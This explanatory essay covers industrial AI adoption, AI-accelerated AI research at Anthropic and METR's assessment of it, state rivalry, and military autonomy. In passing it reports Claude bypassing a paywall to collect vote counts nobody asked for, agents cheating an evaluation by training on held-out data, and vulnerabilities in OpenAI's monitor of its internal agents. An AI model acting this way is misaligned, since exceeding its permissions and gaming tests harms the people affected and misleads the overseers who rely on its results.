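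Narrow AI controllers have been in regular use for years, but general-purpose models rarely run industrial equipment outside trials. The guidance from CISA and its partners places most uses of language models and agents on business networks, away from the machinery, while predictive models typically work closer to it. Krans and Idzikowski expect the first agents with some autonomy to handle narrow, well-understood processes where errors do limited harm. They regard agents that rewrite a plant's control logic without approval as a longer-term prospect.

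Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, reports in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) that agents are already making decisions in early deployments at battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee doesn't say how many of these projects exist or which models they use, so his account doesn't show that language models are running power equipment on a large scale.

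Lee also says that chief executives, boards and investors are pressing plants to adopt AI to raise productivity and beat competitors. This pressure has little to do with measured savings, and it leaves less time for testing. Lee thinks companies would adopt the same products more slowly if they weren't called AI. Dragos sells security to these companies and benefits when they worry, but Lee's account fits what Krans and Idzikowski see on factory floors, where engineers are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their employers.

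### What governments ask operators to do

In their official guidance, the agencies ask owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners still choose AI, the agencies say they should test it away from live equipment, keep a record of every AI component and make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners should also limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

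The agencies warn that an AI model can become less accurate as a plant changes, invent plausible readings, or respond too slowly for the equipment it controls. Connecting the model adds another risk, because an AI service that needs constant access to a plant's network gives attackers another way in. The agencies therefore prefer systems in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant's network.

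The agencies recognise that human oversight is hard to arrange for fast equipment, because trouble can escalate before an operator notices it. For AI that is changing how equipment runs, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from a separate sensor to decide when a person must step in. This uses operators' time better than having them approve hundreds of routine changes, but it works only if the threshold catches the problem early enough for them to respond.

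An owner may also acquire AI without intending to. Some suppliers now build it into industrial devices, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to demand details of any AI features and the right to turn them off. Lee adds that a supplier could go bankrupt or be bought, so a plant's operators should know how they would run it if the AI suddenly became unavailable.

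All of this advice is voluntary. A company that follows it pays for testing, backup systems and staff who can still run the plant by hand, while a less careful competitor can save that money until something goes wrong.

Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory company, predicts that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. In its example, an AI that balances supply and demand on a power grid mistakes ordinary demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. The cause could be as simple as a faulty update or a misplaced decimal point. Gartner recommends an override that authorised operators can always use and a detailed simulation of the plant for testing changes.

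The example is plausible, but the forecast is weak evidence about whether or when such a shutdown will happen. Gartner's announcement includes no probability and no data to support the date, and Gartner sells advice on avoiding such failures.

### Does danger slow adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, however quickly its capabilities improve. Companies have to turn a model into a reliable product, and customers have to change how they work, which took factories decades when they switched to electric motors. In dangerous fields, regulation, liability and certification slow adoption further, and companies have their own reasons to avoid a system they can't control.

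Test results can mislead. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Developers may therefore need years of careful use to learn how a system fails, and a more capable model does not remove that need.

Driverless cars fit this argument best. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and did not offer fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. Cruise lost its permits after one serious accident. Adoption was also careful at the chemical plant, where it took more than a year to go from a trial on one column to regular use.

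It is harder to tell why the factory robots are still in trials. Even if they posed no danger and needed no certificate, a manufacturer would have good reason to wait until they succeeded more often and worked faster.

Data centre cooling supports only part of the argument. In about two years, Google went from having AI recommend cooling settings to letting it control the cooling directly. Google could decide this largely for itself because it owned the buildings and would have borne most of the cost of an overheated server. Eight years later, AI control of cooling was still uncommon in large data centres, even though a failure would hurt few people. Adoption can evidently be slow for reasons other than danger, such as the cost of fitting new software to old equipment.

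The argument also relies too heavily on regulation and liability. The agencies say that existing technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. Compulsory certification should keep out AI that falls short, but where no certificate is required, an owner can install it with little to guide the decision. Liability deters a company only if someone can establish what caused the harm. Lee warns that many plants already monitor their control networks too poorly to explain failures, and that AI will make failures harder to explain.

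Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that AI takes a long time to earn permission for dangerous tasks. That delay offers less protection once permission is granted, because software is easy to copy. Waymo took more than a decade to put driverless cars into public service, but by the time of the school bus recall, more than 3,000 of them had the same fault.

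## Why developers use AI to build the next AI

AI developers can use their models to build better models, which a factory or a taxi company can't do. Their scarcest inputs are skilled researchers and computing power, because few people know how to train a frontier model and developers have to order computing power years ahead. A model that writes code, runs experiments and chooses the next experiment helps developers get more research out of both. A 10% saving on Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 would have been worth about $650 million, even on the lower estimate of that spending.

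Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and in 2025 agents began editing whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In a further stage, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model would design and train its own successor. Anthropic has not reached this stage and does not regard it as inevitable.

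### How the loop works

Developers often give a new model to their own staff before releasing it to customers, a practice called internal deployment. The staff use it to write training code, prepare data and test ideas, so they find improvements sooner. Those improvements go into the next model, which speeds up their work again.

Using AI to speed up AI research makes a small lead more valuable. Suppose one developer's best model scores 11 on a capability scale and its rival's scores 10. If each developer adds one point a month, the gap after a year is still one point. But if better models speed up research so that each score grows by 10% a month, the scores after a year are about 34.5 and 31.4. The rival is still one month behind, but the gap has grown to about three points.

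In this example, the leader's lead, measured in time, never grows. The leader could extend it by keeping its strongest model for its own researchers, so that rivals could neither use the model nor train on its outputs, but it would lose the revenue from selling the model.

The loop also gives developers a reason to grant models wide access. A model that only suggests code saves a researcher some typing. To test ideas by itself, a model needs the company's code, its data and time on its computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips used to train models. Suppose each experiment takes four hours and its result determines the next one. An agent that can start experiments without approval completes six a day. If a researcher who works from nine to five has to approve each one, the agent can start experiments only at nine, one and five, so this line of research goes half as fast, even if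 other teams use the idle chips.

### What holds the speed-up back

If coding takes half of the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the work as a whole gets only 1.8 times faster, because the total time falls to 50% + 5% = 55% of what it was. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

The rest of the work is largely running experiments and interpreting the results. Training runs take time, and a team with more ideas to test needs more chips. Someone also has to decide which problems to use those chips on.

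Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that this implies about √8, or 2.8, times the research output, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and they can partly substitute code for other work. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

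These figures could be too low, because they are based on the assumption that AI helps only with coding. They could also be too high, because AI may write longer code for the same job. Kwa reasons that if researchers could not substitute code for other work at all, faster coding could at most double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers have found uses for much more code, or that much of it is padding or waste. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

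### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The closest outside look at the whole loop of AI helping to build the next AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

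METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. That score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

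Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of released models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

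METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety work.

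The assessment is good evidence that progress on tasks with clear answers has accelerated at one company, but weaker evidence about messier work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose half of past progress came from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress with the same computing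 power takes nine times as much work (3² = 9).

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

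Kwa's figure implies a smaller speedup. Under the same formula, 2.8 times as much research work makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, at the bottom of METR's range. The two estimates are compatible if AI was already helping with much more than code, or if its help grew a great deal after the spring. Otherwise, the true acceleration is probably less than twofold.

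### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of safety rules, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI's contribution to research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

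In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

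On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 9, it published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the assessment and the November 10 statement can both be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

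The announcement is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expects than of what its models can already do. Anthropic was also about to sell shares. 杨 (2026) observes in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that such a disclosure advertises the company's technology while warning investors that new safety limits could slow its business. Anthropic added that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that became possible.

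### Choosing the next experiment

Judgement would remain a bottleneck if models could only carry out other people's ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can design good experiments and learn from the results. It used eight open-ended problems in areas such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 AI chip.

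Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for scoring the models. If the best expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and a model needed 10, the model scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight or very large. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, ignoring chip time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months over the whole period, so recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching good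 results.

TasteVal cannot show whether models pick worthwhile problems, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. They also chose ones with quick, easily checked results, while a developer may wait weeks to learn whether a change to a large training run worked. Models have looked weaker at choosing between research ideas. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which asks models to identify the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model in that test, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

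In Cotra's formula, even a reliable 2.3-fold gain would speed up software progress by only about 1.5 times (√2.3), because it would have the same effect as 2.3 times the computing power for experiments.

### Fewer checks before release

Internal deployment avoids some of the checks on a released product. Customers can't reject a model they have never seen, rivals can't respond to it, and outside researchers can test it only if the developer lets them. But internal use can still affect outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia while working on an internal statistics project, though no one had asked it to.

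Much of the law on AI applies only once a model is released. The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on companies that put them on the market. Its preamble exempts a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether building the next commercial model counts as essential. Some duties start earlier. For example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, even if the model is still in training.

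California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send state officials summaries of their risk assessments for this internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see those summaries, and developers need not publish a report on a particular model until they offer it to others. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed requiring developers to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, but neither state does so.

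### Reasons to limit a model's access

Developers have selfish reasons for caution too. An agent that can read a company's code and start jobs on its clusters can also leak secrets or ruin a training run, by mistake or through prompt injection. A thief would gain most from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The theft is more damaging when the model can help build its successor, because the thief can then use it for AI research too.

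Unreliable agents can also spoil the research. If ten experiments build on one another and each has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. A developer might discover the error after using months of computing power on a model that depends on the flawed result. Agents can also cheat. Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed every attempt for rule violations, and the most common was training on data set aside for checking the model. They found no cheating in the final entries of the newest leading models.

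These losses would fall largely on the developer, so it has good reason to monitor its agents, though the monitoring may not work well. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

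## Rivalry between states and the military use of AI

Governments want a lead in AI because of what they could do with it and because they fear what a rival could do. Armed forces hope to find targets and plan operations faster than an enemy can. Intelligence agencies want help reviewing messages and satellite images, since they collect more than their analysts could ever review, and economic ministries want AI to bring growth. A country that imports chips and models can suddenly lose its supply, so governments also have reason to want them made at home, where they can refuse to sell them to a rival.

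Many of these aims are defensive, but a rival can't easily tell. Suppose one state builds a large data centre to help its analysts detect attacks sooner. The same machines could also help plan an attack, so its rival builds one too. The first state takes this as a sign of hostile intent and builds another. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their response leaves it no safer than before. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

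Military and civilian uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the two often work in the same way. An inspector trying to distinguish them would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

Whether AI favours attack is more disputed. The greatest fear is that a leading state could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. James Fearon, another contributor, thinks this very unlikely even with AGI. He argues that the attacker could never rehearse such a complex strike in the real world, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep their controls off any network. If Fearon is right, even an overwhelming economic and military lead would not make it safe to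 invade a nuclear-armed state. But Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might attack its rival's AI projects first.

The contributors also disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about who has which capabilities, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but a state that thinks it is ahead, or fears it is behind, has good reason to hide its progress.

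### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a slowdown is impossible often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. A small example shows when the comparison holds.

Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race, each gets 1. Any racing also brings a catastrophe with probability p, in which case both states get −10 instead. Racing alone is therefore worth

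(1 − p) × 4 + p × (−10) = 4 − 14p

By the same calculation, each state gets 1 − 11p if both race, and a state that holds back while the other races gets −10p.

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 3.3 | 3 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 3 | −1.2 | −2 |

When p is 0% or 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint when 4 − 14p falls below 3, which happens once p passes 1/14, or about 7%. Above that, neither state gains by breaking a truce that the other is keeping. But if the other state is racing, racing is still the better response, because 1 − 11p is greater than −10p unless catastrophe is certain. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt,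 after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much each state trusts the other to hold back. At a 10% risk, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that its rival will too. At a 20% risk, a 31% chance is enough.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this argument with a slightly different model, in which the winner gains whatever the loser loses. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only if p is below W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10%. The essay replies to writers such as Hunter Ash, who holds that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only for someone who values winning more than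 avoiding catastrophe.

Ash mainly worries about losing, because a state that held back could not retaliate against a rival that secretly built a powerful and obedient AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because states could so easily break out of it. The essay is correct that the cost of losing does not affect the cutoff, but that cost does affect how much trust a truce needs. If the state left behind gets −5 in the example instead of 0, the cutoff stays at 7%, but at a 10% risk each state must be 93% sure the other will keep the truce, up from 69%. Ash and Aschenbrenner are wrong about the type of game but may still be right that a truce would be fragile.

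The two states may also disagree about the risk, in which case the more confident one can keep both racing. If one state puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, seeing this, will race too, though it expects the race to leave it worse off.

### American policy since 2025

In January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. In July, his administration published an action plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan proposed fewer rules for developers, faster permits for data centres and power lines, exports of American chips and models to allies, and tighter controls on sales to rivals. It also called for research on controlling AI and government tests of the security risks of frontier models.

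Trump issued two further directives in June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum (NSPM-11). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees them as a turn towards caution after a period in which companies were left fairly free to act. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum in the opposite way, because it replaced a Biden-era policy that prioritised governance with one that prioritises fast adoption. Both readings may be fair, since a government can want to watch more closely what companies build while hurrying to use it.

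In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump responded the next day, saying some guardrails were possible but blaming "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins".

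In the game's terms, Trump seems to put p very low and the value of winning very high. A leader with those beliefs would race even if China credibly promised to stop. Whether China can be trusted matters only to someone who thinks the risk is above the cutoff.

### What China is racing for

China's best-known AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan, aims to increase use of the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It includes no method for measuring these percentages, so they are more useful as a signal to local governments and state companies than as a test of success.

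Chinese officials have also begun to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. On November 3, 2026, the national planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But an essay and a plan for legislation don't show that China would accept a slower pace.

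Americans who want to race China to AGI often assume that China is racing too. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first. There is little published evidence that Beijing has such a programme. Its targets are for the adoption of AI, and Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which would be odd if they were pursuing a decisive lead.

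Some Chinese companies, however, openly aim to build the most advanced AI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said since 2023 that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which would be hard to manage without trying to reach the frontier.

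The emphasis on adoption may also reflect a shortage of chips. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. A country that can't train the largest models has good reason to concentrate on using smaller ones well, whatever its ultimate aims. If the shortage does explain the emphasis, Chinese policy could change quickly once chips become plentiful. The evidence suggests that the Chinese state is mainly pursuing adoption and self-sufficiency for now, while some Chinese companies pursue general AI with the state's approval.

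### Export controls and distillation

The United States has tried to protect its lead by limiting what China can buy. In October 2022 it banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the government tightened the limits to cover those too.

The policy has since changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics argue that the sales ease the chip shortage the controls created.

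Armstrong and colleagues' model provides a safety argument for the controls, since a leader that is far ahead can be careful without being overtaken. But the argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to be careful, and Trump's stated reason for keeping the lead is to win. In China the controls look like an attempt to hold the country back. They gave Beijing a reason to fund its own chipmakers and to use its control of other supplies, and each side could call its measures defensive. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. It then suspended the broadest restrictions as part of a truce with Trump.

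Besides acquiring chips, a country's rivals can narrow its lead in AI through distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale".

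Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), one American official said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle this. By Anthropic's count, about 13 million of the exchanges went to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the better-known company.

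Distillation can help a developer catch up with a stronger model, but copying that model's answers is not enough to overtake it. Distillation also makes a lead less valuable to the company that paid for it, which gives developers another reason to keep their strongest models for internal use.

### Why armed forces remove the approval step

Some attacks leave too little time for a considered decision. A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 30 seconds, and several may arrive together. Patriot, an American air defence system, can therefore fire automatically. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts two fatal Patriot errors during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one with human approval and one without. In the first, a battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had very little time, trusted the system and approved the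 shot, which killed both airmen. Days later, another crew readied its launchers against a missile that did not exist. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired at once and killed the pilot of an American fighter jet.

Jamming gives armed forces a second reason to let drones steer themselves. A pilot who flies a drone by radio loses control when the enemy drowns out the signal, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Ukrainian companies have built drones that can finish the attack alone once the pilot has picked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those numbers are rough because they come from interviews with people who build and use the drones, but an army would find it hard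 to refuse even half that gain. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which can't be jammed. This keeps the pilot in control, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag.

The third reason is a shortage of people. A force of 1,000 drones needs 1,000 pilots if each drone has its own, but only 50 supervisors if one person can oversee 20 drones. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes, though, the supervisor has six seconds for each decision, and approval means very little. An army short of soldiers will be tempted to let the drones do more without approval.

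Approval can become a formality even when there is time for a closer check. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mostly checking that the person was male. The Israeli military denied this and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the report is accurate, the officers behaved much like the programmers who approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, though the officers' mistakes would have far worse consequences.

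Most of these systems leave the choice of target to a person, or are meant to. There is less evidence of weapons that choose their own targets. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and other weapons programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had picked out and killed a person on its own.

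Military leaders have also made speed a goal in itself. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the American armed forces in an AI strategy that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release and created a board that could waive testing and other requirements not set by law. One of his seven priority projects is to develop agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Leaders of the seven projects must report each month on how fast they are deploying AI, and officials will base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. A commander who keeps a slow approval step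 could look bad on usage well before anyone knew how the step affected missions.

Defense One (2026) observed that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct its operations (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the work by December.

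### Rules on human judgement over force

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take this to mean that a person must approve each attack, but it doesn't. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the kinds of weapon that the policy distinguishes:

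| Type of weapon | What the person does | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets | Human in the loop |
| Supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Human out of the loop |

The policy permits all three. A commander can exercise judgement by studying the area, deciding that the weapon suits it and switching the weapon on. The policy also requires thorough testing in realistic conditions and an approval process before the military develops or fields an autonomous weapon. Those tests may protect civilians better than a hurried operator could, if nobody waives them.

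Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered a review and update of the policy within 90 days (Tan, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the update could radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy and need only notify Congress afterwards, so some senators want to put parts of it into law. A Senate panel approved rules that require people to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and require the weapon to record how it chose its targets (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Senate's defence bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).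 But people can keep a weapon under supervision only while they have a working link to it, and jamming removes that link.

China's public position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. At United Nations talks in 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any weapon an army would want to buy has all five features, so the ban would permit almost everything now in development. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

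Chinese military researchers share Hegseth's interest in speed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that the team said would take human planners 48 hours. The speed doesn't show whether the assessments were good, but it gives American planners a reason to want something just as fast, and Hegseth's strategy must have the same effect on Chinese planners.

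### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic disputed who decides what a military AI may do. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

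Anthropic agreed to loosen its usual terms but would not permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei accepted that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to run them. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it switched to other products.

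Because Hegseth had acted under two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

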